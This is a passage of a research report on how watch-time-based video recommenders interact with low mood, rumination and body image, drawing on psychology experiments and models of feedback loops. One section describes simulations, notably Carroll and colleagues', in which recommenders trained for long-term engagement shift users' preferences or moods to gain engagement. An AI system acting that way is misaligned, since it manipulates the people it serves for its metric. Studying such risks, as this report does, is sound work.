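Eye tracking suggests that where people look also depends on whose body is on the screen. Jansen, Nederkoorn and Mulkens (2005), in *Selective visual attention for ugly and beautiful body parts in eating disorders*, showed women photographs of themselves and of others. Women with symptoms of eating disorders looked more at the parts of their own bodies that they found ugly, and at the attractive parts of other women's bodies. Women without symptoms did the reverse. On an app where people watch strangers and also film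 themselves, women with symptoms would see both kinds of picture. Their long looks at features they dislike in themselves are hard to describe as interest in the ordinary sense.

### From photographs to video feeds

None of these experiments timed people watching short videos, and a feed differs from a grid of faces in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. Unlike a photograph of a stranger, a video about a break-up has a story, which gives the viewer a reason to stay for the ending. Someone looking at a grid can already see the other faces, but someone watching a feed has to swipe without knowing what comes next. The app also records only that the video is playing, whereas an eye tracker records where the person looks.

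Some studies have used more realistic material. Rudich-Strassler, Hertz-Palmor and Lazarov (2022), in *Looks interesting*, built a news website with sad and positive articles and let people browse it freely. The 30 participants with high levels of depression spent relatively more time looking at the sad articles than participants with minimal symptoms did. This suggests the bias is not limited to photographs of faces. But a news page shows several articles at once, so it resembles a page of thumbnails more than a full-screen feed.

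Most research on short videos has not tested whether people in low mood watch sad ones for longer. *Portrayals of Depression on TikTok* (2026) recorded which symptoms appeared in 210 videos about depression, but did not measure how long people watched them. The studies of donated TikTok histories by Masood and colleagues and by Vombatkere and colleagues included estimates of watch time, but did not compare users by mood. A direct test would need to measure mood and watch time in the same people, ideally on good days and bad ones. Most of the laboratory studies compare different people, so they provide little evidence about how one person's attention changes from day to day.

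### Rumination

One likely reason people in low mood look longer at sad content is rumination, which is repetitive thinking about one's distress and its causes. The psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema, whose work made rumination a central topic in depression research, described it as a passive habit. People who ruminate go over how bad they feel and why, often with a sense that they are making progress, but they seldom find anything they can do about it.

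A viewer who recognises her own situation in a video about loss could easily start thinking about it, and the video keeps the subject in front of her. She may start deliberately, hoping to understand what went wrong, and then find it hard to stop. People with depression seem to have more trouble than others clearing negative material from working memory, the small store of whatever a person is currently thinking about.

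Rumination could also produce replays. A viewer might play a video again to hear a sentence that seemed to describe her, or she might stop following it and think about her own life while it loops. The app would log the same number of seconds either way. No experiment described here has measured replays and rumination together, so this account is only plausible, though it fits the slow disengagement seen in the laboratory.

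Researchers also disagree about whether such thinking is always a problem. Many distinguish brooding, or dwelling on how bad things are, from reflection, a more deliberate attempt to understand one's feelings. Brooding is more consistently linked to depression than reflection is. Hur's interest in attention grew out of the analytical rumination hypothesis, which proposes that depression evolved to help people concentrate on difficult problems. On that view, someone who replays a video about a failed friendship may be working on a problem of her own. Hur told Dolan that researchers cannot tell from current evidence whether the bias serves this purpose or is a symptom, as is usually thought.

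### Choosing to feel sad, or to feel calm

Some people in low mood choose sad material even when they could easily have something else. In *Sad as a Matter of Choice?*, Millgram, Joormann and colleagues (2015) showed happy, sad and neutral pictures to women with and without depression. After each picture, participants could press one key to see it again or another to see a black screen for the same length of time. Both groups chose to see happy pictures again more often than sad ones, but the depressed women chose sad pictures more often than the other women did. In a second experiment, 62% of depressed participants chose to listen to sad music, compared with 24% of the others.

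The researchers concluded that people with depression sometimes want to feel sad, perhaps because sadness is familiar and fits how they see themselves. Yoon, Verona and colleagues repeated the music experiment in *Why do depressed people prefer sad music?* (2020) and found the same preference. They also asked participants why they chose their music, and many who chose sad music said it was relaxing or soothing. Yoon and colleagues therefore argued that depressed people were looking for calm, which sad music happened to provide.

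A third experiment by Millgram and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They taught participants to strengthen or weaken their emotional reactions by thinking differently about a picture, then let them choose which to do. Depressed participants chose to strengthen their reactions to sad pictures more often than other participants did. Sad music may be soothing, but deliberately feeling worse about a sad picture probably isn't. However, Millgram and colleagues inferred a motive from the choice, while Yoon and colleagues asked people why they chose as they did. Both explanations could be right, for different people or different material.

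This disagreement affects what a feed should recommend. A person who wants calm might be just as happy with videos of rain on a window or slow piano music, which aren't distressing, while a person who wants the familiar feeling of sadness might find those videos irrelevant. Recommending more sad videos would give the second person what she wants for now, but would help the first only by chance.

### Company, help and checking for threats

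Sad material can also show people that others feel as they do. In another study from 2020, Akram, Drabble and colleagues asked people to rate internet memes about depression. Those with symptoms found the memes funnier and easier to relate to than other people did, and more likely to improve a depressed person's mood. Videos may offer similar recognition. In *Portrayals of Depression on TikTok*, 63.8% of the videos mentioned at least one experience outside the official diagnostic symptoms, most often "putting on a front". Someone hiding her mood from her family might watch such a video twice because it is the first accurate description of her experience she has found.

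Others are looking for help. They may want to know whether what they feel is depression, how someone else got through it, or how to talk to a doctor. We can't learn much about this motive from the laboratory studies, because the photographs of sad faces they use contain no advice.

A viewer may also keep watching a video because it worries her. Anxiety and depression often occur together, and anxious people do not always look away from what they fear. In free-viewing experiments, people with a phobia of spiders tended to avoid pictures of them. But when Lange and colleagues (2004) put a live spider beside a television and told participants to watch the programme, the most fearful kept looking at the spider and at the door. A video that lists warning signs of an illness, or shows a friend in distress, may hold attention for a similar reason, even if the viewer does not like watching it.

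The table applies these motives to the 35-second video from the beginning of this report. Each viewer plays it twice and then swipes.

| Why she keeps watching | What she would want next | Watch time |
|---|---|---|
| She is ruminating | Something that interrupts the train of thought | 70 seconds |
| She is working through a problem | Another perspective on it, or time to think | 70 seconds |
| Sadness feels familiar | More videos in the same mood, at least tonight | 70 seconds |
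| The music calms her | Something quiet, whether or not it is sad | 70 seconds |
| She recognises her own experience | Other people who have been through it | 70 seconds |
| She is looking for help | Practical advice, and then to be finished with the subject | 70 seconds |
| She is checking for a threat | Reassurance, or no reminder of it at all | 70 seconds |
| She is comparing her body with the creator's | Possibly nothing with bodies in it | 70 seconds |

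The entries in the right-hand column can differ. People who are looking for help may type a search, and people who want company may read the comments. But many viewers do neither, and one motive can replace another during a single video. Someone might start watching because the speaker makes her feel less alone and still be watching on the fourth play because she is ruminating. The app would add up the seconds from all four plays.

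## Why looking longer is not the same as wanting more

### From a long watch to more of the same

Adding points for predicted watch time to a ranking formula rests on the assumption that a user who watches one video for longer than others values it more, and that showing her more like it will serve her well. A feed that uses this formula can therefore follow a long watch of a sad video with more sad videos.

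An app's record that a user watched for longer is usually accurate, unless the video was playing with nobody watching, but it is less clear that she valued the video more. Chang and colleagues, whose YouTube Shorts model scores consumption separately from positive or negative reactions, compared videos that people went on to like with videos they went on to dislike. The two groups had nearly the same consumption scores, but their positive-negative scores differed by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations. Some of this contrast arises because the engineers designed the model to keep the two scores separate. Even so, the amount of a video someone was likely to consume was a poor guide to whether they would like it. A short watch is also ambiguous, since the viewer may have quickly got what she came for.

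A distressed user who valued a video may still not want another like it, especially if she was looking for help and found it. The platform uses her watch time on the last video to choose the next one, but the tenth video on a theme is usually worth less to her than the first. Most people swipe sooner as they get bored, but someone who is slow to leave sad videos may keep watching them long after they stop helping her.

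### A model of inconsistent preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show that a platform can make people worse off in this way even if its only goal is to make them happy. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would move the bowl.

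In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one body and one viewing history. Four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever she would otherwise do with that time.
- q is the probability, after each video, that the reflective self still wants another.
- p is the probability that a video hooks the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. The researchers call this "moreishness".

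A session has two parts. At first the reflective self is still getting something out of the videos. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each is worth v − W to her. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a video fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs her W, because she could have spent the time on something else. So:

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

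average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app. The platform can measure session length but not net value. The table illustrates this with invented figures, where v is 3 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hooks the impulsive self | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
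| Videos stay interesting for longer | about 0.947 | 0 | 19 | 38 |
| Videos are harder to leave | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| Videos are harder still to leave | 0.90 | about 0.952 | 30 | 0 |

If a platform starts with the first feed and sees sessions grow from 10 videos to 19, it can't tell whether the user's benefit has nearly doubled or nearly halved. If it keeps making videos harder to leave, her sessions lengthen until she gets no net benefit from the app, and making them any harder to leave causes her to quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in their model, when only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest sessions is always worth exactly zero to the user.

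Their main theorem covers feeds in which everything can vary at once. If the feed that maximises session length differs from the one that maximises the user's benefit, then the first feed either is more moreish or holds her interest longer while giving her less per video. The second case can occur even when she isn't watching on impulse. A viewer who wants to know whether she is depressed might watch twenty vague videos when one clear one would have answered her question.

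In the model, engagement is a good guide when no video is very moreish and all are about equally valuable. The feed with the longest sessions is then close to the best one for the user. This fits with people often enjoying their feeds, and it means the argument against watch time has to be about particular kinds of video and particular viewers.

The model does not fit sad videos exactly. It counts videos per session, not seconds per video, so we have to treat each replay as another item. It describes the impulsive self as drawn to what it sees, whereas someone who is ruminating may dislike every minute, although the formulas require only that she keeps watching without deciding to. It also assumes that she can predict, before opening the app, how much good a session will do her, which may be hard after a bad day. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) presents a milder version in which no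 impulsive self takes over. The user weighs how enriching each item is against how tempting it is, and both these qualities and their weights differ from person to person.

### Goodhart's law and the average user

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people turn it into a target. Watch time may be a fair guide to value across all the videos on a platform. But a platform that ranks by watch time shows people the videos with the longest predicted watch times, and these are more likely than others to be videos that people find hard to leave for reasons unrelated to value.

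Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly said in 2018 that people engage more with posts as they get closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues quote the remark in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a review that summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

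For most users and most videos, a longer watch probably means a better video, but for a small group of users watching sad videos, it may mean a worse one. A model trained on everybody's behaviour would mostly learn the majority's pattern and apply it to the minority.

Suppose a platform tests a new ranking on 100 users. It makes 95 of them better off by 1 unit each and makes five people in low mood worse off by 4 units each. The total gain is 95 − 20 = 75 units, or an average of 0.75 per user, so a team that looks only at averages would approve the change. The average would still be positive if the five lost almost 19 units each.

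In this example the team can at least measure value. If it measured watch time instead, the five would probably seem to benefit too, because they watched for longer. Breaking the results down by group would then hide the harm that the same breakdown of value would reveal.

The new ranking may still be right for the other 95. A recommender system ranks videos separately for each user, so the platform can use the new ranking for only some users.

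Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking typically shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. If well-being fell by one standard deviation for one user in 20 and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations. A test that finds no effect on average well-being therefore can't rule out serious harm to a small group.

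Staff from several platforms at the workshop said they frequently saw large differences in how groups respond, by country, age or amount of use, while others thought such differences were rare. The review gives the example of diet videos, which may be fine for many people but not for someone with an eating disorder. It also describes how researchers adapted YouTube's recommender system to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, instead of reducing the average. This approach doesn't require a platform to know who is vulnerable.

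### Experiments on engagement and stated preferences

Several experiments have compared what people engage with to what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

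People preferred the engagement-based tweets by only 0.06 standard deviations, and when the tweets were political, they rated the engagement-based ones 0.18 standard deviations lower. Judging by usage alone, the preference would look much stronger, because users whom Twitter kept on a chronological timeline saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The engagement-based tweets also expressed more sadness, by 0.22 standard deviations, and left readers slightly sadder, by 0.09. They left readers slightly happier as well, so the ranking seems to have favoured emotion in general.

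Engagement matched stated preference weakly overall and conflicted with it on one theme. This pattern comes from politics rather than depression, but it resembles the one that may affect sad videos.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than the engagement-based timeline. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side, so giving people what they say they want can also narrow a feed. The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, and a platform with millions to choose from might get different results.

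Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, went further and built recommenders for both kinds of preference. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They trained models on the answers, then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. For 2,504 of them, the two models chose different articles:

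| Result | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off afterwards (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (out of 7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A platform that counted clicks or asked people whether they had enjoyed the article would choose the first model. A platform would choose the second only if it asked people whether they felt better off or would come back. The experiment measured reactions to a single article, so it can't show whether people would stay with the second service for months.

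Meta has tested survey answers on a much larger scale. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that appears in randomly chosen viewing sessions and asks how well a video matches the user's interests. The company's earlier rules for identifying interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning users agreed with slightly less than half of the matches the rules identified. Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers, which raised precision to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

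The figures show that a platform can improve on its usual behavioural rules and also gain engagement, but they don't show what Meta would do if improving on them reduced engagement. Asking users how well a video matches their interests is also a poor way to detect distress. A teenager who has just lost a friend could truthfully answer that a video about grief matches her interests very well and still be better off without another one.

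Newer studies let people shape whole feeds. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults said they preferred high-quality news sources, but their engagement showed no such preference. The feeds they put together were less similar to the engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were.

How people express their preferences seems to matter. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) built feeds from interviews about what users wanted. Participants preferred these feeds 48% of the time and the baseline feed 29% of the time. Those who set their preferences manually in a structured format were about evenly split. *Compass* (2026) tested a system that adjusts feeds to written preferences. Its users rated their time as better spent than users of an ordinary feed did, but the difference was not statistically significant. They wrote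 most of their preferences, such as "Beatles History" or "New York Restaurants", in response to a post they had just seen or something in their day. Requests are harder to write when the problem is a mood that runs through videos on many subjects.

None of these experiments compared people in low mood with others. They make it plausible that distressed viewers' watch time doesn't match their preferences, but they don't show how large the mismatch is.

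### Surveys, "Not interested" buttons and retention

Surveys are the most direct alternative to watch time, but users answer so few of them that platforms have to predict the rest. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions explained roughly 4% of the variation in actual answers. Wording also affects the answers. Cunningham and colleagues report that asking whether a post is "worth your time" sets such a low bar that most people give it a 4 or 5 out of 5.

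Meta's model predicts how a user would rate a video largely from the main system's predictions of what she will do, such as watching or liking it. This is a particular problem for a distressed user. If a long predicted watch usually goes with a good rating, the model may predict a good rating for a sad video she can't stop watching, and so repeat the mistake of treating watch time as interest. Her own survey answers could correct this, but she may seldom see the survey. Meta adjusts for people who don't respond, and lists survey bias among the problems it still has to reduce. The adjustment would help with low mood only if Meta's data included something that tracked it.

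When a question appears straight after a video, she answers it in the same mood in which she watched the video. Some platforms instead ask about the last session at the start of the next one. This gives her time to reflect, but her answer then covers dozens of videos and doesn't identify the ones that made her feel worse.

A "Not interested" button lets a user reject a video directly, so the feed doesn't have to predict whether she wants it. Kaplan and colleagues found that pressing it on TikTok usually reduced a topic more than skipping did, though skipping worked about as well in five of their fifteen runs. Of their three topics, fitness is the closest to body-image material. When accounts started watching fitness videos again, the topic returned in four of the five runs where they had skipped those videos and in two of the five where they had pressed "Not interested".

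Most platforms at the workshop said, however, that only a few percent of users touch any ranking control other than following accounts. Making controls easier to find can help, and one platform raised use as much as tenfold. But the button still requires the reflective self to act while, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the impulsive self is in charge. Someone who replays a video because it describes her life may not think of it as unwanted until the next day, when it has gone from the screen, so a platform would be wrong to assume she wants more like it because she didn't press the button.

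Long-term retention shows whether a service benefits its users more reliably than watch time does, because people eventually abandon services that do them no good. This takes time, so a short test would have given the wrong answer at both YouTube and Facebook. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of users kept on the old version for comparison. When Facebook removed some quality rules for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

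Retention is a less reliable signal for people who have little else to enjoy. With the earlier figures, a feed so hard to leave that it adds 30 unwanted videos to each session would give most users 20 − 30 = −10 per session, and they would quit. If low mood halves a user's W, the value of doing something else, but leaves the value of the videos unchanged, the same session is worth 25 − 15 = 10 to her, so she stays and watches 40 videos. The platform would record her as one of its most loyal users, partly because the rest of her life had become less rewarding.

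### When people misreport what they want

One objection is that nobody can observe a reflective preference either, and people often misreport what they want. They may say they want serious journalism because it sounds respectable, then read gossip because they like it. In the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the model of actual preferences a paternity scandal. Participants enjoyed the second model's choices more, and it isn't obvious that their ideals should count for more than their enjoyment.

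Low mood makes it harder to tell what a viewer wants. The experiments with sad pictures and music suggest that some depressed people choose sad material deliberately. What a viewer asks for may also change with her mood, and what she asks for when calmer is not necessarily what she really wants. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model, but do not prove, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. *Recommendation and Temptation* leaves open whether enrichment means stated preferences, long-term benefit or something else.

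The objection is a good reason to doubt any platform that claims to know what a user really wants, whether or not the platform should be allowed to act on that belief. It is a much weaker defence of watch time, because treating a long watch as a sign of value is also a guess about something the platform can't see.

Surveys and watch time also go wrong for different reasons. A person may give a flattering answer, but her answer doesn't become more favourable just because she was slow to swipe. A platform can therefore use a small number of survey answers to find where watch time is misleading, and rely on watch time elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction rises as sessions get longer and then falls, the videos are probably valuable but hard to leave.

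They also suggest a test that doesn't depend on what people say. A platform can insert a pause into the feed, giving users a chance to reflect on whether to keep watching. Someone who still wants to watch will continue, while someone who was just hooked is more likely to leave. If many people leave at the pauses, the videos before them were probably moreish.

Tests of such a pause should take into account that the sleep-reminder experiment on the Chinese platform raised late-night use. Luo and colleagues conclude that platforms should judge such interventions by their long-term effects on the whole system. A pause would also miss some of the people it is meant to identify, because a viewer who feels she has nothing better to do may keep watching after it.

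## How recommendations and mood can reinforce each other

### The feed loop and the mood loop

When a viewer lets a sad video play twice, the app is likely to recommend more like it. If those videos make her sadder, she may linger even longer on the next ones. But a feed can also fill with sad videos without changing anyone's mood.

In the feed loop, watch time changes the system's estimate of what she likes, the estimate changes the feed, and the new feed gives her more chances to watch similar videos. Her mood can stay the same throughout. In the mood loop, the feed also lowers her mood. People in a low mood tend to look longer at sad content, so she gives the system more watch time to learn from.

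Automated accounts have no mood, so they can show the feed loop on its own. Amnesty International's accounts showed it by watching sad videos, and *AutoLike* (2025) reports a similar result from software that steers a TikTok account towards a chosen topic and emotion. TikTok showed 1.4 times as much sad content as in a comparison run when the software aimed for "Sad Pets", and about 2.2 times as much when it aimed for "Sad Cats".

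The sleep-reminder experiment on the Chinese platform shows the feed loop in real people. Only about 18% of users in the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others, but eight weeks later late-night use in the boosted group was still 3.6% higher. Luo and colleagues attribute this to what the system learned from that brief exposure.

A system might infer just as much from one bad evening of viewing by someone who had seldom watched a sad video. But the experiment didn't measure mood, and the feeds changed only slightly. Gaming videos' share of recommendations rose the most, from 3.92% to about 4.07%.

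### A small model with invented numbers

A simple model can separate the two loops. All its numbers are invented. Let s be the share of sad videos in a user's feed, and let d be her level of low mood, where 0 means none. In each round, the feed responds to her mood, and then her mood responds to the feed:

next s = 0.05 + a × d

next d = 0.2 + b × s

In this example, a user with no low mood gets 5% sad videos. The user we are considering would have a low mood of 0.2 even if she saw no sad videos. The number a is how far the feed moves towards sad videos at a given level of low mood because she watches them for longer. The number b is how much the sad videos lower her mood.

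Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.5. In the first round, the sad share is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.21. That raises her low mood to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.305, which raises the sad share to 0.294 in the second round. It then goes to 0.328 and 0.341, and settles at 0.35. Each increase is 0.4 times the one before, because a × b = 0.4. Combining the two equations gives the share at which the feed settles:

s = (0.05 + 0.2 × a) ÷ (1 − a × b)

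| Case | a | b | Sad share | Low mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feed ignores her mood | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| The videos don't affect her mood | 0.8 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Both loops operate | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Both operate, but the feed responds half as strongly | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The share of sad videos in the feed rises by 30 percentage points when both loops operate, but 16 of those points would occur even if the feed had no effect on mood. A very sad feed is therefore not evidence that the feed made its user sad.

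Halving a, the strength of the feed's response, reduces the share to 16%, which is lower than if the videos had no effect on her mood. Halving b, the videos' effect on her mood, would only reduce it to 26%. Halving a does more because it also removes half of the rise that would happen even if the videos didn't affect her mood. A platform also controls the feed's response and can weaken it, for example by capping how often a theme can appear.

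If a × b reaches 1, each increase is as large as the one before, so the share keeps rising until it hits its ceiling. With a at 0.8 and b at 1.25, it climbs from 21% to 42%, 63% and 84%, and reaches 100% in the fifth round. With the same a, the feed would eventually fill up even if a × b were only 0.79, because the formula then gives a share of exactly 1.

### What published models assume and prove

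*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) describes the same kind of threshold in a model of one user's interest in an item or type of item. In the simplest version, the user's next level of interest is (1 + k) times the current level, plus a constant. Interest settles if k is slightly below zero and grows exponentially if k is above zero. The small model above works the same way, with a × b in place of 1 + k.

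Their main theorems allow for chance. They assume that interest above a certain level always has some probability of rising, and interest below it always has some probability of falling. If the system keeps showing her the item forever, her interest will at some point move further from where it began than any given limit. If the average push away from the middle is also strong enough, her interest heads for one extreme and stays there.

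The researchers then simulated a user choosing from 100 items, five at a time. Each click raised her interest in an item and each refusal lowered it. Four of the five recommenders soon narrowed to about five items, while one that chose at random changed her interests much more slowly. The best remedies were to keep exploring at random and to keep adding new items. Video apps add new items all the time, but this may not help a user who is interested in sadness as a theme if many of the new videos are sad.

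*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a system that never recommends anything harmful, but whose users may find harmful items elsewhere if they reject its recommendations. The researchers prove that if users' tastes are fixed, the recommendations that attract the most clicks also cause the least harm, because each click keeps the user from looking elsewhere. Adding a penalty for harm, however large, then does not change the optimal recommendations.

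That result no longer holds if each item a user chooses shifts her tastes towards it. In simulations based on film ratings, the researchers counted a film as harmful if it had the worst parental-guidance rating in any category. For science fiction, the probability of a harmful choice was 5.4% with a system that assumed tastes were fixed and 3.7% with one that planned for changing tastes. The probability of a click was also higher with the second system, at 81% rather than 75%.

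By analogy, a feed that removes every self-harm post could still show permitted melancholy clips in a way that makes a user more likely to search for worse material elsewhere. The model describes how this could happen but is not evidence that it does.

Neither model includes mood. Some newer ones do, but they provide little evidence about real moods. In *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation*, Jain, Pitsko and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 users for 30 days. Their system normally recommends videos for engagement, but changes strategy when a user's negative emotions persist. The researchers report better emotional recovery and steadier moods among the simulated users.

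However, they inferred the simulated users' emotions from the simulated behaviour. They classified users who interacted a lot and watched consistently as happy, and users who scrolled a lot and watched little as stressed. A person who spent the evening replaying sad videos might therefore be classified as happy.

In *First, do no harm*, Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) lower an item's score more when the item is riskier or the user is more vulnerable, and raise the scores of items that might help. They tested this on film ratings, using a language model to rate each film's risk. Harmful films made up 9.2% of the top ten recommendations for a user with no vulnerability, and none for a user just over halfway up the vulnerability scale. A standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.220 to 0.162.

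The researchers set the user's vulnerability themselves, and nothing she watches can change it. This corresponds to b = 0 in the small model. The simulation shows that the method changes the list of films, but it can't show that the new list makes anyone feel better.

*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose fatigue, emotions and preferences change as they use a recommender system. It adjusts their behaviour to match real interaction logs. But several different moods could produce the same logged behaviour, so matching the logs doesn't show that the simulated emotions are accurate.

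### What a system could gain by changing a user's state

The system described so far only responds to the user's mood. A system trained to maximise engagement over weeks could also increase engagement by changing her mood. A system that considers only the next video scores it by how long she is likely to watch it. One trained on long-term engagement also credits the video with what she watches later, including any extra watching caused by a change in her mood.

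Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a user watches for 60 minutes on a normal day and 80 minutes on a day when she feels low. A comedy clip would hold her for 20 seconds, while a sad clip would hold her for only 15 but make a low day tomorrow one percentage point more likely. That adds 1% of the 20-minute difference, or 12 seconds, to her expected watch time. The sad clip therefore yields 27 seconds in total, compared with 20 for the comedy clip, and the system recommends it. The system can do this without any concept of sadness if it has learned that people with similar histories watched more the day after such a clip.

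The incentive depends on how low mood affects use. If people who felt low used the app less, the same training would favour videos that cheered them up.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, demonstrated this kind of incentive in a simulation of user preferences. They assumed that people's preferences drift towards whatever the feed is likely to satisfy, and they made users with certain preferences more predictable and therefore easier to engage. They trained one system to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over a longer period. A third version of the long-term system was penalised for moving preferences away from where they started, or from where they would have gone with random recommendations.

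| Average score per simulated user | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term engagement with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, judged by current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The same choices, judged by starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, partly by changing users' preferences. Judged by their original preferences, its recommendations had almost no value. The short-term system also shifted preferences, though less, so a system can change its users without any incentive to do so. The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which manipulation would increase engagement, and they note that not all real settings are like this.

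Some platforms train their recommendation systems for long-term results. Carroll and colleagues mention such work at YouTube and Meta, and *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a framework for Pinterest that ranks items partly by how likely users are to save them and return to them later. Getting users to return is an ordinary business goal, and a platform can achieve it by recommending useful things.

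None of this work shows a deployed system changing people's moods to gain engagement. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". The Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues comes closer to real use, but it didn't test whether the small changes in readers' moods affected how much they later used Twitter.

### Evidence that content changes mood

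The mood loop requires b to be above zero, meaning that sad content makes people feel worse. The best evidence that it does, and that people who feel worse then choose more of it, comes from web browsing. *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) reports four studies of 1,145 people in total.

In the first two studies, 287 people browsed for 20 minutes a day over five days, and 447 others browsed for 30 minutes on a single day. They then submitted their browsing histories, and the researchers measured how negative the words on each page were. People who read more negative pages had more symptoms of poor mental health, but the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.14, so each measure accounted for about 2% of the variation in the other.

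Many of the participants also rated their mood before and after browsing. If their mood was one standard deviation worse beforehand, the pages they read were 0.08 to 0.10 standard deviations more negative. If the pages were one standard deviation more negative, their mood afterwards was 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations worse, after adjusting for their mood beforehand.

The product of these two links, roughly equivalent to a × b, is less than 0.01, compared with 0.4 in the small model. A loop that weak would add almost nothing to a bad mood. The true figure may well be higher, because imprecise measurements tend to make both links look weaker. These people also chose their own pages, and a recommender system that responded to each choice could strengthen the link from mood to content.

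In the third study, an experiment, Kelly and Sharot randomly assigned 102 people to read either two very negative pages or two neutral ones. The negative pages left people in a worse mood, with a standardised coefficient of −0.50. (The article prints the two groups' average moods the wrong way round, but its text and regression both show this effect.) Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. Those who had read the negative pages chose pages with an average negativity score of 0.034, compared with 0.026 for the others, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations.

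This is good evidence that reading negative pages lowers mood for at least a few minutes. It is weaker evidence that low mood leads people to read negative pages, because the two groups differed in what they had just read as well as in how they felt. Someone who has read about a disaster may look for more news about it out of curiosity. A better test would lower people's mood with something unrelated to the pages, such as music.

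The fourth study tested labels on search results. Participants chose between three results for the same search, and about half saw a scale beside each result showing whether the page tended to make people feel better or worse. Those who saw the labels chose fewer negative pages, though the result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043). In a follow-up, all 200 participants saw the labels. They chose positive pages 48% of the time and negative ones 24%, and felt better after the more positive pages. The follow-up had no group without labels, so it can't show how much the labels improved mood.

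Kelly and Sharot don't recommend using such labels alone, because a page about smoking and cancer may be unpleasant to read and still save someone's life. Labels would also be harder to use in a full-screen feed, which has no list of results to put them on. The studies analysed only text and included only adults, so they didn't measure how strongly videos affect teenagers.

Experiments on short videos mostly concern body image. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of research on TikTok and eating disorders, covers 22 experimental and quasi-experimental studies. Several found that people were less satisfied with their bodies after watching videos of workouts, thin dancers or people posing than after other videos. In *#ForYou?*, women's satisfaction with their bodies fell after they watched videos promoting eating disorders, compared with that of women who watched neutral ones.

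Mood and body image don't always change together. *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media* summarises an experiment with 120 women aged 17 to 25. Those who watched videos meant to inspire fitness felt worse afterwards than those who watched videos about art, and compared their appearance with other people's more. But they were no more dissatisfied with their bodies than the women who watched art videos.

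These experiments compare videos that researchers picked, so they test whether content affects viewers but not whether a feed then responds to the change. One study in the TikTok review followed people for nine weeks and found that those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with videos about restrictive eating. This part of the study was observational, so their interest in such videos could have come from something else, such as friends who shared them.

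### What weakens the loops

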